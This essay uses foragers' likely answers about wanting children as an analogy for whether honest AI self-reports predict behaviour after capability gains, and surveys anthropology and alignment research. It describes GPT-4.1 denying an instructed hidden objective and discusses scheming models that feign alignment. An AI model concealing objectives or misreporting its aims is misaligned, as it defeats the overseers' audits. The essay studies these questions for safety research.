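# Whether pre-modern humans would have sincerely reported fitness-aligned values, and what follows for trusting AI self-reports

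## What is the thought experiment, and what does it test?

Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success. The genes people carry today are mostly those whose earlier carriers left the most copies. But when people grew rich and gained reliable contraception, they had fewer children than they could have raised. The thought experiment tests whether anyone could have predicted this by talking to our ancestors. Suppose a questioner travels back 50,000 years and asks a woman in a band of foragers whether she values what natural selection shaped her for. She has no motive to lie, and she answers sincerely that she wants children, wants them to live, and wants her sister's children to do well. The question is how much the questioner could learn from this reassuring answer about what people like her would do once they had wealth and reliable contraception.

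The puzzle interests people in AI safety, who try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. AI companies train models by reinforcing some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. This can produce a model that acts well in training, but it doesn't show the company what the model wants. An obvious remedy is to make the model honest and then ask it whether it is aligned, meaning whether it has the aims its developers intended. But if an honest ancestor would have given a comforting answer that didn't help predict later behaviour, an honest AI model might do the same.

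The thought experiment combines two ideas that usually appear separately. The first is an argument about evolution that Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The second is the hope that developers could check an AI system's aims by questioning it. No one seems to have published the combination in exactly this form.

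### What selection rewarded, and what people want

"Reproductive success" is a loose phrase for what selection favours. The exact quantity is inclusive genetic fitness: an organism's success at passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives' reproduction, with each relative counting in proportion to relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton worked the idea out in 1964, and a short inequality, Hamilton's rule, captures the part about relatives. A gene that disposes its carrier to help a relative will tend to spread when

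rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a given gene in one of them has a copy in the other because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. For full sisters, r is 1/2.

Suppose a woman can either raise one more child of her own or give the food and time to her full sister, who could then raise three more. Here r is 1/2, B is 3 and C is 1, so rB is 1.5, which is greater than C, and selection favours the gift. Counting gene copies gives the same result. A child carries half of its mother's genes, so raising her own child adds 0.5 copies of any given gene, on average. A niece or nephew carries a quarter, so three of them add 0.75. With only two, the options would be equal. If the women shared just one parent, r would fall to 1/4, three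 nieces or nephews would no longer make up for the lost child, and selection would favour keeping the food.

Someone who simply wants children would refuse the trade at three nieces, and probably at five. By the standard of fitness, that would be an error. But wanting children would seldom lower her fitness, because such clear trades are rare, and a woman who wants children and is fond of her relatives will mostly act as someone maximizing fitness would. A questioner who watched her for years might never find out whether she valued children or fitness.

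In AI research terms, the training objective is the quantity that a selection or training process rewards. For evolution it is fitness, and for an AI model it is the reward, or the loss, which is a measure of error that training reduces. A proxy is something an agent wants for its own sake that was correlated with the training objective in the conditions that shaped the agent. Sweetness, sex, the good opinion of the neighbours, and babies are all proxies. Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment but now leads them to Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people pursued and what selection rewarded was small at first, and technology widened it.

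In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight shows how people cite the proxies when they explain everyday choices. If you ask a friend, Alice, why she bought a grapefruit or started a weekly board game night, she will mention hunger or fun. She is very unlikely to mention the number of her genes in future generations. Dynomight borrows a list of seven such goals from psychology: immediate bodily needs, safety, friendship, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. The essay concedes that selection never worked on any of these separately. If a man is wonderful at making attractive people laugh but leaves no descendants, the genes that made him funny don't spread. Talk of what evolution "tried" to make people want is shorthand for this process, in which only the number of gene copies passed on matters.

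### Which question does the ancestor answer?

"Do you value what natural selection shaped you for?" can mean two things, and the thought experiment works with only one of them.

Taken literally, the question is about gene copies, and nobody 50,000 years ago could have understood it. If the questioner explained the case of the sister and the three nieces, the woman might well say that she'd rather have her own child. That answer would be honest and alarming, and it would leave no puzzle, because the questioner would have found out by asking.

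The question, in words she already had, is whether she wants many living children and grandchildren and a thriving family. The thought experiment depends on her honestly answering yes. That answer sounds like a desire for fitness, and a questioner without a very good theory of human motivation could easily have taken it for one.

It is unclear whether she would have said yes. Econlib (2010), an economics website, quotes a passage from *The Moral Animal* in which Robert Wright argues that selection got people to reproduce mainly by making them love sex, and then love the babies who arrived nine months later. They need not have expected the babies or had a strong conscious desire for children. An ancestor like that might have talked warmly about her husband and the children she already had, but cared little about having more. *Evolution Solved Alignment*, an essay written against Soares's conclusion,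 cites the command to "be fruitful and multiply" and the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines as signs that at least some pre-modern people consciously pursued something close to fitness. The essay treats this as evidence that selection worked well. But the more pre-modern people would have sincerely said yes, the worse a guide their answers were to the small families that came later.

### The proposal to just ask

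The simplest version of the proposal is to build an AI that does not deceive anyone and ask what it intends to do with power before giving it any. If it says it intends to take over, its developers don't deploy it. This is appealing because tests show only what a system does in the tests, and a model's inner workings are hard to read, but an honest system could presumably report plans that no test would have uncovered.

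Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, imagine a "truth serum for AIs", a technique that turns a language model into a version of itself that is truthful to the best of its knowledge. They think this would be very useful. A developer could release the honest version in place of the original, or keep it in-house and use it to audit the original for alignment before deployment. More speculatively, the developer could use the honest version's assessments to help set rewards during training.

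Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, call their version interrogation, which means systematically questioning a model about its knowledge, behaviour and objectives. They expect this to become a more formal part of alignment audits as models get better at introspection, but say its main weakness is that models can lie.

Both groups are trying to detect lies. The honest model that Wang and colleagues describe would expose cases where a model acts in ways that it "itself understands are flawed or unsafe", but honesty can't expose flaws that the model doesn't understand. Likewise, a forager who had never imagined contraception was not hiding her views about it.

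### Soares's argument from evolution

Soares's essay argues that capabilities, meaning what a system can do, carry over to new situations better than alignment does. His central analogy is natural selection, which he argues selected apes for fitness without producing humans who aim at fitness in their thinking. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could hardly have done either for the sake of fitness, since they weren't capable of the abstract reasoning this would take. Humans can reason this way, and can follow the calculation about the sister and the nieces, but they did not start eating and mating on the basis of such calculations. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and make them calculate their fitness deliberately instead.

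From this he predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend to domains far beyond its training, but its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. His explanation is that many different kinds of training push towards good reasoning, while nothing pushes as hard towards any particular goal. He imagines a company before the turn whose systems pursue the goals its staff describe to them, let themselves be removed from games on request, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment turned out to be easy. Soares expects good results of this kind to create a false sense of security, because they come from before the turn.

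His evidence in that story is measured behaviour. He does not discuss asking the system what it values, or imagine anyone asking the apes. He comes closest in another essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), where he asks readers whether they care that their children have genomes, whether moving their children to silicon would destroy almost everything they value about them, and whether they would agree to die right now so that an entity made from their atoms could work flat out at spreading their genes. He expects readers to find the last offer unattractive. *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a gentler offer, a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery that prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect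 that most parents would eventually accept it, and conclude that people like children, families and fun and do not much care about propagating DNA.

Like the offer of three nieces, these questions separate two things that go together in ordinary life. But they are put to modern readers, who know what a genome is and live after the change. The answers are good evidence that people today don't value fitness as such. They don't establish what an ancestor would have said about herself, or what anyone could have inferred from it.

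### The argument in full

Put together, the evolutionary argument and the proposal to ask give something like this:

1. Natural selection rewarded inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people it produced wanted proxies for fitness, such as food, sex, status and children, and did not want fitness itself.
3. In ancestral conditions the proxies and fitness went together closely enough that a person could honestly have described herself as wanting what selection rewarded, in whatever words she had for it.
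4. After a large capability gain (modern technology and wealth), people with much the same nature had fewer children than they could have raised.
5. So an honest, reassuring report from before the gain did not predict conduct after it.
6. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter: it rewards behaviour, and it can leave a model with proxies that match the training objective only under training conditions.
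7. So an honest, reassuring report from an AI model does not, by itself, show how the model or a stronger successor will act after a capability gain of its own.

One historical case is enough to refute the claim that an honest and reassuring agent must be safe. It doesn't show how often such agents are unsafe. An agent's report may still be useful evidence, so a person could accept all seven steps of the argument and still want to ask an AI about its values.

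Some steps in the argument are much firmer than others. The claim that selection rewards fitness is close to true by definition. The claim that an ancestor would have given the reassuring answer is an empirical one about people who left no writing, and Wright's account of human motivation already gives some reason to doubt it. Most critics would focus their objections on the analogy between selection and AI training, since developers, unlike evolution, can foresee problems and adjust. Soares grants that this gives humans a better chance than natural selection had.

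Another complication is that the thought experiment moves from the ancestor to her descendants. She lives and dies a forager, and the people who take the pill are her remote great-grandchildren, so her statement about herself may have stayed true all her life. The argument needs her to represent a type of creature, so that her answer is evidence about anyone with her nature in any surroundings. One way to address this is to imagine the same woman carried forward in time as an infant and brought up in a modern city. Both versions have parallels in AI, since a company may give the same model new tools and more time to think, or may train a more powerful successor and hope that what the old model reported still holds.

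### Sincere, accurate and lasting reports

Everyday talk of honesty runs together several things that this argument has to keep apart.

A sincere report is a statement about oneself that the speaker believes. Wang and colleagues study roughly this property, since they count a statement as a lie if the model that generated it believes it to be false, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. An accurate report matches the motives that drive the speaker's conduct now. A sincere report can be inaccurate. For example, a man may believe he wants a big family for its own sake when he is really motivated by the standing it gives him among his neighbours. Someone who lies to flatter the questioner may also describe his own motives accurately by accident. A lasting report is an accurate one that stays true after the speaker gains new abilities, knowledge or options.

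The ancestor's yes could have failed at either of the later stages. She may have sincerely said she wanted as many living children as she could raise, when this was never quite what motivated her. A better psychologist might then have caught the mistake at the time. Or her report may have been accurate, but people with the same nature came to want something else once they had other ways to spend their lives. In that case, no amount of insight into her motives at the time would have been enough, because her report contained no mistake to find.

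Scheming is a different kind of failure, in which an AI knowingly pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to act against them. Its reassuring report is therefore insincere. Li and colleagues show that this kind of deception can be total, but also that it may be treatable. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, an ordinary task together with a hidden objective and instructions to keep the objective secret. In one case, the model had to book flights and secretly use only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. Asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the model denied it every time. The researchers then trained it on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts, half of which had it give a wrong answer and admit the error when asked. After this training, it admitted to hidden objectives almost every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers' score for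 distinguishing models with a hidden objective from models without one rose from 0 to 0.98.

This is an encouraging result about sincerity, but confessing required little self-knowledge and no foresight. The hidden objective was an instruction in the model's prompt, so the model only had to be candid about it. The training also didn't stop the model from carrying out the hidden objective, which it did about as often as before. Other attempts to make models sincere have been less successful. Wang and colleagues tried a range of techniques on models that lie in certain situations, and their best combination of training and prompting raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

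Even if the work succeeded completely and every model's self-reports were sincere, the argument from the ancestor would still hold, because the woman 50,000 years ago was not scheming. She had no plan to have two children and take up pottery, so she had nothing to confess that would have warned the questioner, and she would have passed a perfect lie detector test.

One proposal for getting around this is to ask an AI for a promise instead of a report. *Honorable AI*, an essay on how an AI might help humanity through the arrival of superhuman systems, suggests finding a human-level AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations and offering it a deal. The AI promises to block all other attempts to build such systems for a thousand years and to leave half of the universe to humans, and in return its makers let it grow more capable. Dishonourable AIs would promise too, as the essay acknowledges,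 so the plan depends on picking an honourable one. *Honorable AI* assumes that most honourable AIs would be much less kind to humans if they hadn't promised, and it relies on the promise to constrain what the AI does later, not as evidence of what the AI already wants.

That is a sensible response to the problem with the ancestor, who only described herself and made no commitments. But it still depends on some part of the AI staying the same as its capabilities grow, in this case its willingness to keep its word. The essay describes strict honesty as fairly common among humans and easy to adopt, but speculates that the ability to make commitments that survive a great deal of learning and growth is rarer and significantly harder to acquire.

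## What would pre-modern people have said they wanted?

So far the forager has answered one rather vague question, but people's answers depend a great deal on what a questioner asks. A woman may badly want children without wanting as many as she could have, and there may be other things she wants more. Five questions separate these possibilities. The first is the closest to what selection rewards, and the last leaves her the most room to answer as she likes:

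1. Do you want to maximize copies of your genes?
2. Do you want as many surviving descendants as possible?
3. Do you want children and grandchildren?
4. What would you give up for them?
5. What do you want most from life?

We can't ask these questions of people who lived 50,000 years ago. The nearest substitutes are interviews with recent foragers and small-scale farmers, surveys in countries with high birth rates, and old texts.

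### Do you want to maximize copies of your genes?

Until very recently, nobody could have understood a question about whether they wanted inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human had an explicit concept of it before the 20th century. A woman 50,000 years ago lacked the theory, but unlike Soares's apes, she could probably have followed the reasoning.

Teaching a pre-modern woman a word for "gene" would not have been enough for her to understand genetic fitness. Yudkowsky notes that humans share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees, so someone who counted shared genes would mistake a chimpanzee for a close relative. Only the variants that differ between people count towards fitness. Even if she had understood this, she would not have known how to act on it. Biologists began to understand the full range of things that lead to reproductive success,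 including the exchange of favours and costly displays of quality, only in the last century. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent agent that tried to maximize fitness without this knowledge would have failed badly.

She might also have had her own theory of heredity. ProSocial World's *What Small Scale Societies Tell Us About Our Own Child-Bearing Decisions* (2015), an overview of the anthropology of reproduction, describes several peoples in lowland South America who believed, at least until recently, that the semen of several men builds up to make a child. They thought a baby with more fathers was likely to be stronger. If a questioner translated "copies of your genes" as "children of your line", a man there would have thought of some children who carried none of his genes.

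Yudkowsky argues that selection didn't build in the concept of fitness because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal can't foresee that the fat it eats in autumn will keep it alive through the winter and let it breed in spring, but if fat tastes good, it will look for more. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt good. Adding foresight to existing appetites was a much smaller change than replacing them with a single desire for fitness and all the knowledge needed to achieve it. Yudkowsky doesn't offer a test of this argument about what was easy for selection to produce, but the historical point doesn't depend on it.

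The questioner would therefore have learned nothing about an ancestor's motives from her blank look, because even a woman whose every choice happened to maximize her fitness couldn't have said that it did.

### Do you want as many surviving descendants as possible?

Anyone who can talk about children and grandchildren can understand this question without knowing any biology. The best available evidence suggests that many women would have said no.

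The evidence comes from the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who get about two-thirds of their diet from crops and the rest from fishing, hunting and gathering. They rarely use modern contraceptives. *Why Do Women Have More Children Than They Want?* (McAllister, Gurven and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 305 Tsimane women aged 15 to 45, about a fifth of all Tsimane women of childbearing age, and with 216 of their husbands. The interviewer asked each woman how many children would be best for her to have "so that you can live well", and told her there were no right or wrong answers.

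On average, the women's ideal number of children was 4.6. At the birth rates of the time, a Tsimane woman would have 9.1 children over her life. About 13% of Tsimane infants die, so roughly eight would survive infancy, still far more than the women's ideal. Most of the women passed their ideal by their mid-thirties.

Two things may have biased the figure, in opposite directions. Mothers rarely gave a number lower than the number of children they already had, perhaps because that would imply one of them was unwanted. This would raise the average. Some of the women also lived near the market town of San Borja, where they met people with small families and may have attended family planning workshops, which would lower it. After adjusting for age and number of existing children, McAllister and colleagues estimated the ideal at 3.7 children for women near town and 5.1 for women further away.

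Both doubts apply least to women under 25 in the remote forest villages, who had few children to justify and little contact with the town. They named 4.3 children on average. Women in those villages have about eight children, of whom up to a quarter die in infancy, so McAllister and colleagues expected the younger women to end up with around two more than they wanted. But the younger women's answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 2.8), so some probably named seven or more.

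Men wanted more children than women did. Husbands living far from town said they wanted 6.3 on average, over one more than their wives. McAllister and colleagues suggest that this is because each child is generally less of a burden on a man than on a woman. *Fertility intentions and outcomes in Indonesia*, a study of disagreements between spouses about family size, cites the same pattern among the Mpimbwe, a farming people in western Tanzania. A questioner who asked the forager's husband first might have heard a more fitness-aligned answer.

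The ideal family sizes that Tsimane people reported seem to have partly reflected what they wanted. Among couples who did not want another child, 51% had one within three years of the interview, compared with 65% of couples who did. The gap is modest, and near town and in the forest, women who had passed their ideal number of children were about as likely to have another baby as women who had not reached it.

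The bigger problem is the wording of the question. A woman asked how many children would let her live well will think about food and work as well as children. She might have agreed if the interviewer had asked whether she would like ten children if they would all thrive and her relatives would feed them. The Tsimane answers show that, given the burdens these women expected from raising children, they did not want as many as possible. The answers are weaker evidence about what the women would have wanted without those burdens.

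Some pre-modern writers advised against large families for similar reasons. The Greek poet Hesiod, writing for farmers around 700 BC, recommends having only one son, so that the household's wealth will grow. He then concedes that Zeus could easily provide for more.

People's behavior doesn't always show what they wanted. ProSocial World's overview says that people in small-scale societies by and large behave "as if they're striving to maximize their fitness", and that most European couples before the late 19th century tried to raise as many children as they could once they had married. But the evidence for both claims is mostly records of births, marriages and deaths. A couple who kept having children may have wanted them all, or may have wanted sex and had no good way to prevent pregnancy. The overview also says that people in small-scale societies aren't necessarily trying to have as many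 children as possible themselves.

### People who gave no number

In many surveys, a substantial share of women don't give a number when asked how many children they want. They say "up to God" or "don't know". *Uncertain future, non-numeric preferences, and the fertility transition* (Hayford and Agadjanian, 2011) reports that 10% or more of women answered this way in 9 of the 26 African countries with recent survey data. "As many as God sends" would be the answer the thought experiment needs if it meant "as many as possible", but demographers have offered several other readings.

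The oldest view goes back to the demographer Ansley Coale, who argued in 1973 that birth rates fall only after having children becomes a matter of conscious choice. Van de Walle (1992), in *Fertility transition, conscious choice, and numeracy*, took this to mean that people must first form precise numerical goals for their families. On this view, a woman who says "up to God" has never thought of family size as something to decide, so she isn't hiding a number. If most of our ancestors were like her, they would have had no view either way about maximizing their descendants.

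Frye and Bachan (2017), in *The demography of words*, used 19 years of data from 32 countries to study women who gave no number when asked how many children they wanted. Such answers become rarer mainly in the early stages of a country's move to smaller families, and their two most reliable predictors were a woman's education and whether she knew about contraception. This suggests that a pre-modern woman, who had no schooling and had never heard of the pill, would very likely have answered "up to God".

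Hayford and Agadjanian argue instead that a woman declines to name a number because she can't predict how many of her children will live. They used a 2006 survey of 1,680 married women in 56 villages in southern Mozambique, an area with high child mortality, one of the world's worst HIV epidemics, and many husbands away working in South Africa. Local child mortality, deaths from HIV and the household's economic position all predicted whether a woman would give a number, and the stability of her marriage mattered less. This explanation would also fit ancestral conditions well. A forager who expected to lose some of her children, but didn't know how many, might want a family of a certain size and still see no point in naming a number of births.

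Sometimes women have a number of children in mind but keep it to themselves. *The tongue is venomous* (2001), a study of Fulani women in rural Mali, found that the women thought about children in numbers and had a good grasp of local birth and death rates. They avoided saying the numbers aloud because they believed it would bring supernatural harm. The thought experiment assumes that the forager has no motive to lie. A Fulani woman has none either, but she has a strong motive to be vague, and an outsider could easily mistake her caution for having no opinion.

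*A New Look at the Determinants of Nonnumeric Response* found that women in Costa Rica who gave no number for how many children they wanted often expressed clear preferences when asked about past or future births. Hayford and Agadjanian also describe earlier work in Guatemala and northern India, where women who gave no number seemed to want families of all sizes rather than especially large ones.

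The survey question is also strange. As White, Hall and Wolff show for Kenya, the standard version asks a woman to imagine going back to before she had any children and choosing exactly how many to have in her whole life. They note that this takes some numeracy. It also takes some practice with hypothetical questions, and even people with plenty of both may not answer. *Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size*, a recent study of people aged 42 to 50 in several countries, reports that up to 13% of men and 7% of women, depending on the country, said they didn't know or refused to give an ideal number.

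Someone who answers "up to God" is being honest but hasn't said how many children they would like, so a questioner should not count the answer as a yes.

### Do you want children and grandchildren?

Here the answer is much clearer. People in very different societies have said yes, and often with great feeling.

In Genesis, God rewards Abraham by promising him descendants as numerous as the stars. Rachel, who is childless, tells her husband Jacob that she will die if he doesn't give her children. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, writing in China in the 4th century BC, ranks having no descendants as the worst way to fail one's parents. He excuses the legendary emperor Shun for marrying without telling his parents because Shun might otherwise have had no heir.

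Similar ideas are common in parts of Africa today. *Ancestral Beliefs and Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Álvarez-Aragón, 2025) studies the belief that dead ancestors influence the living, want their lineage to continue, and may be reborn into it. People who hold these beliefs have more children. Álvarez-Aragón attributes the difference specifically to the motive of continuing the lineage, using first-hand data, original ethnographic information, and historical and present-day surveys. Here, the reason people give for wanting descendants is correlated with how many they have.

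The Tsimane women who said that about five children would be best also admired people with more. When McAllister asked women near town to name a good or influential woman in their village, nearly half chose one of two sisters, who each had one more child than average for their age. Asked to name a good man, about three-quarters chose someone whose wife had more children than average for her age. This doesn't show that they admired these people for their children, since most of the reasons they gave were generally traditional, such as being good at gathering food or being a good mother. But a woman can admire a large family and still not want that much work herself.

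People give many reasons for wanting children, but few involve wanting descendants for their own sake. A 16-year-old Tsimane said a large family is good because daughters help make chicha, a home-brewed drink, and sons hunt and fish. In Genesis, Rachel envies her sister Leah, who has already had four sons. Mencius treats an heir as something a man owes his parents. All of these people could sincerely say yes if asked whether they wanted children, but a questioner who heard only the yes would not know why they wanted them.

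*Evolution Solved Alignment* makes the strongest claim of this kind, that old noble families consciously pursued something close to fitness. They certainly cared about heirs, arranged marriages carefully and kept track of their ancestors. But they were usually trying to preserve a house, with its name, property and rank, and a house can continue without the family's genes. Roman aristocrats often adopted grown men as sons. After the emperor Augustus lost two grandsons, he adopted his stepson Tiberius, who was not a blood relation and later succeeded him. Blood still mattered to Augustus, since he made Tiberius adopt Germanicus, the grandson of Augustus's sister.

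A story in Genesis separates lineage from genes even more sharply. Onan's brother has died childless, and custom requires Onan to father a child with the widow. The child would count as his brother's, so Onan avoids making her pregnant. Genetically the child would have been Onan's own, and someone who wanted to maximize his fitness would have welcomed the chance. Onan cared about whose heir the child would be.

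These cases support a modest version of the claim about nobles, which is that many powerful people consciously wanted their line to continue and said so. That would have sounded very much like a desire for fitness, and it would usually have led to similar behaviour. But continuing the line is still only a proxy for fitness, and the Roman and Hebrew examples show where the two differ.

### What would you give up for them?

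People can say they want descendants without giving anything up, so to learn how much someone values them, a questioner would need to ask what she would trade for them. There is very little evidence that anyone asked pre-modern people this directly. The Tsimane interviews come closest, because a woman who said that five children was best for living well was in effect saying that having a sixth would mean giving up too much.

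Yudkowsky describes how people would behave if they cared only about fitness. A woman past childbearing age would look after her grandchildren until she became so sick that she consumed more than she contributed, and would then kill herself. People like this would give up anything for a large enough gain in descendants.

Nisa, a !Kung woman of about fifty from the Kalahari Desert, spoke about her family very differently. The anthropologist Marjorie Shostak began interviewing her in 1971, and the resulting book, *Nisa: The Life and Words of a !Kung Woman*, contains the best-known first-person account of a forager's life. Nisa had spent most of her life gathering and hunting in the bush. She told Shostak that in your heart "your child, your mother, and your father are all equal", and that the death of any of them brings the same pain. She soon added husbands to the list.

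Nisa's ranking matches relatedness, which is 1/2 for a child, a mother or a father, but relatedness is only one part of Hamilton's rule. A young daughter may have many children of her own, and an elderly mother will have none, so a person concerned only with fitness would mourn the daughter far more. A husband is normally not a relative. He matters to fitness because he feeds the children and may father more, and a woman could find another husband to do the same. Nisa didn't grieve for her husband as someone she could replace. She said that she missed him every night, although she also worried at once about who would feed her children and help her raise her newborn.

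Nisa's words are evidence against the idea that she valued everything else in her life only as a means to having descendants. They are limited evidence, because her grief doesn't show what she would have given up for each of these people, and she wasn't saying which of them she would save. The 1990 edition of Shostak's *Nisa* notes that she had four children and that none survived. She had thought more than most people about what losing a child means, and she still placed the loss of a parent beside it.

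The clearest example in the old texts of a value placed above a child's life is Abraham's obedience to God. When God tells him to sacrifice his son Isaac, Abraham builds an altar, ties Isaac up and takes out the knife before an angel stops him. The story treats this as his greatest act of faith, and God rewards him by repeating the promise of descendants, which depended on Isaac. Rachel, by contrast, says that she would rather die than have no children. Both are characters in a sacred story, so they are evidence of the ideals of the people who composed and preserved it. Those people seem to have thought that children were worth great sacrifices, but that a few things mattered more.

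### What do you want most from life?

The open-ended question matters because a person can answer every narrower question sincerely and still leave out most of what she cares about. When people talk freely about their lives, they often mention children, but they also mention many other things.

Nisa's happiest childhood memory is of her father coming home with meat over his shoulder. She loved honey and being given food, and said that hardly anything made her unhappy except stingy people. As an adult she spoke warmly of her husband Tashay and complained that a later husband, Besa, wanted sex every night. She also defended having lovers, partly because each man brings something different, such as meat, money or beads, and asked, "Does one man have enough thoughts for you?" An evolutionary biologist could explain how each of these preferences helped her ancestors reproduce, but Nisa described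 the things she wanted as good in themselves or useful for living well.

More systematic evidence comes from the Hadza, a people of about a thousand in northern Tanzania, many of whom still hunt and gather most of their food. In *Why Hunt? Why Gather? Why Share?* (2022), Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella asked 56 women and 54 men why they foraged and why they shared food outside their households. The researchers interviewed people in private. They first let them answer in their own words, then used pictures to have them judge and rank motives that anthropologists had proposed.

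In their own words, the Hadza typically said that they foraged to get food and shared because they had a good heart. Dynomight's friend Alice would give the same sort of answer about her grapefruit. When the Hadza ranked proposed motives for foraging, both sexes ranked feeding the family, sharing and showing skill highest. Women were more likely than men to put family near the top, and men were more likely to put skill there. Returning favours ranked first among the reasons for sharing outside the household.

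These questions were about food, so it would be wrong to conclude that descendants didn't matter to the Hadza. But the answers show how people explain themselves when asked about daily life. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues say that many evolutionary researchers distrust such interviews because people tend to give only their immediate reasons, and sometimes just repeat the question. In one exchange they cite, someone was asked why they wouldn't eat honey with hyena meat in it and answered that there was hyena meat in it. For the thought experiment, though, immediate reasons are what a questioner would hope to hear.

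McAllister also asked 76 Tsimane women what a child needs for a good life. The women ranked ten things, including health, influence in the community, schooling and Spanish. Nearly nine in ten put at least two of hunting, fishing and farming among their top three. These mothers were thinking about how their children would live, as well as how many they would have.

Mencius thought childlessness was a son's worst failure, but he didn't include having children among the three great joys of a good man. The joys he lists are that the man's parents are alive and his brothers are well, that he has nothing to be ashamed of, and that he can teach the most talented students. In Ecclesiastes, a book of the Hebrew Bible, the speaker says that a stillborn child is better off than a man who has a hundred children and a long life but doesn't enjoy it, even though that man would have had greater reproductive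 fitness than almost anyone who ever lived.

### How well can these people stand in for ancestors?

None of them lived as people did 50,000 years ago. Nisa knew cattle herders and Europeans, and some of her lovers gave her money. Tourism and missionaries have brought grain and cash to even remote Hadza camps. The Tsimane are mainly farmers, so their children can do useful work that a forager's children might not. The Tsimane villages near one Catholic mission have also been in contact for more than fifty years with a church that encourages large families. Marlowe warns in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution* (2005) that contact with more powerful farming or herding peoples can quickly change how foragers live. Many Pygmy groups, such as the Mbuti, now speak only the language of their farming neighbours.

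Anthropologists disagree about how much this matters. Revisionists argue that groups like the !Kung have been part of a wider economy for so long that researchers can learn little about ancient foragers from their way of life. In *Global process and local ecology*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell defend using evolutionary ecology to study such groups, although they too reject much of what earlier researchers wrote about the !Kung. Marlowe, who takes a middle position, thinks that working out how climate, plants and animals affect recent foragers can help researchers infer how ancient ones would have differed. That approach is promising for diet or group size, but it's harder to see how it could show what ancient foragers would have said they wanted.

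In interviews, people may tell an outsider what they think the outsider wants to hear, and demographers have long worried that this affects answers about family size. Some Tsimane women near town may have had family planning advice from medical staff, and so might have expected an educated visitor to approve of a low number. Nisa is one person, speaking through a translation. World History Commons' *Nisa, The Life and Words of a !Kung Woman by Marjorie Shostak*, a guide for students, says that Shostak was drawn to Nisa because she told stories well, and that Shostak's own feminism led her to study !Kung women. Shostak still thought Nisa was typical of them, and she may have been right, but a gifted storyteller is likely to be unusual in other ways too.

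Texts have the opposite bias, since nearly all surviving ones were written by educated men or for rulers and priests. They also tend to say what people ought to want. Mencius insisted that childlessness was a terrible failing, so some of his contemporaries presumably needed persuading. Families who cared a great deal about their descendants were also more likely to record them, so the written record probably exaggerates how much other people cared.

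These problems weaken some conclusions more than others. Hebrew herders, Chinese philosophers, Bolivian farmers and African villagers all valued children. It would be a strange coincidence if they had each come to do so separately while earlier foragers did not, so a wish for children is very likely to be old. The evidence that women wanted fewer children than the maximum is much narrower, because it relies heavily on one people and one way of asking. Hayford and Agadjanian report something similar for the Mozambican province they studied, where the typical woman wanted 4.3 children and birth rates implied 5.4, but about 15% of women were already using modern contraception.

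### The likely answers

For a forager woman 50,000 years ago, the evidence supports roughly these answers:

| Question | Likely answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want to maximize copies of your genes? | She would not have understood it, even with a patient translation. | Close to certain |
| Do you want as many surviving descendants as possible? | Probably no. She might have named a moderate number or said that it wasn't hers to decide. Her husband might have named a higher one. | Low to moderate |
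| Do you want children and grandchildren? | Yes, and she would have meant it. | High |
| What would you give up for them? | A great deal, but not everything, and not always more than for her parents or husband. | Low, because hardly anyone has asked |
| What do you want most from life? | A mixture of food, love, family, good company and respect, with children prominent in it. | Moderate for the mixture, low for the order |

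The thought experiment needs pre-modern people to give a reassuring yes, and the only question they would clearly have answered yes to is the one about children and grandchildren. The argument therefore works best against a questioner who mistakes that yes for an answer to the question about having as many descendants as possible.

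## Would those reports have been accurate?

One way to check whether a sincere answer was also accurate is to compare what people said they wanted with what they did. Another is to ask how well people generally know their own motives, which psychologists have tested in experiments on living people.

Checking what people say they value against what they do can be hard, because behavior that seems to lower fitness can raise it. Someone who cared only about having descendants would still sometimes delay a birth or even abandon a baby, because a mother who has too many children too quickly may end up raising fewer.

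### Birth spacing among the !Kung

The demographer Nancy Howell found that !Kung women who foraged around Dobe, in the Kalahari, typically went about four years between births. These long gaps needn't be a sign of restraint, because selection doesn't favour as many births as possible, as the ornithologist David Lack had already shown in birds. When parents have more hatchlings, each chick gets less food and more of them die, so the brood that leaves the most descendants is smaller than the largest one the parents could hatch.

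The same reasoning applies to birth intervals. Suppose a woman has T fertile years and leaves i years between births, and that s(i) is the share of her children who survive when she spaces them that way. The number of children she raises is then roughly

(T / i) × s(i)

Over 20 years, a woman would have ten children at two-year intervals or five at four-year intervals. The shorter interval leaves more survivors unless it cuts the survival rate by half or more. If 25% of children survived with the shorter interval and 60% with the longer one, she would raise an average of 2.5 children instead of three.

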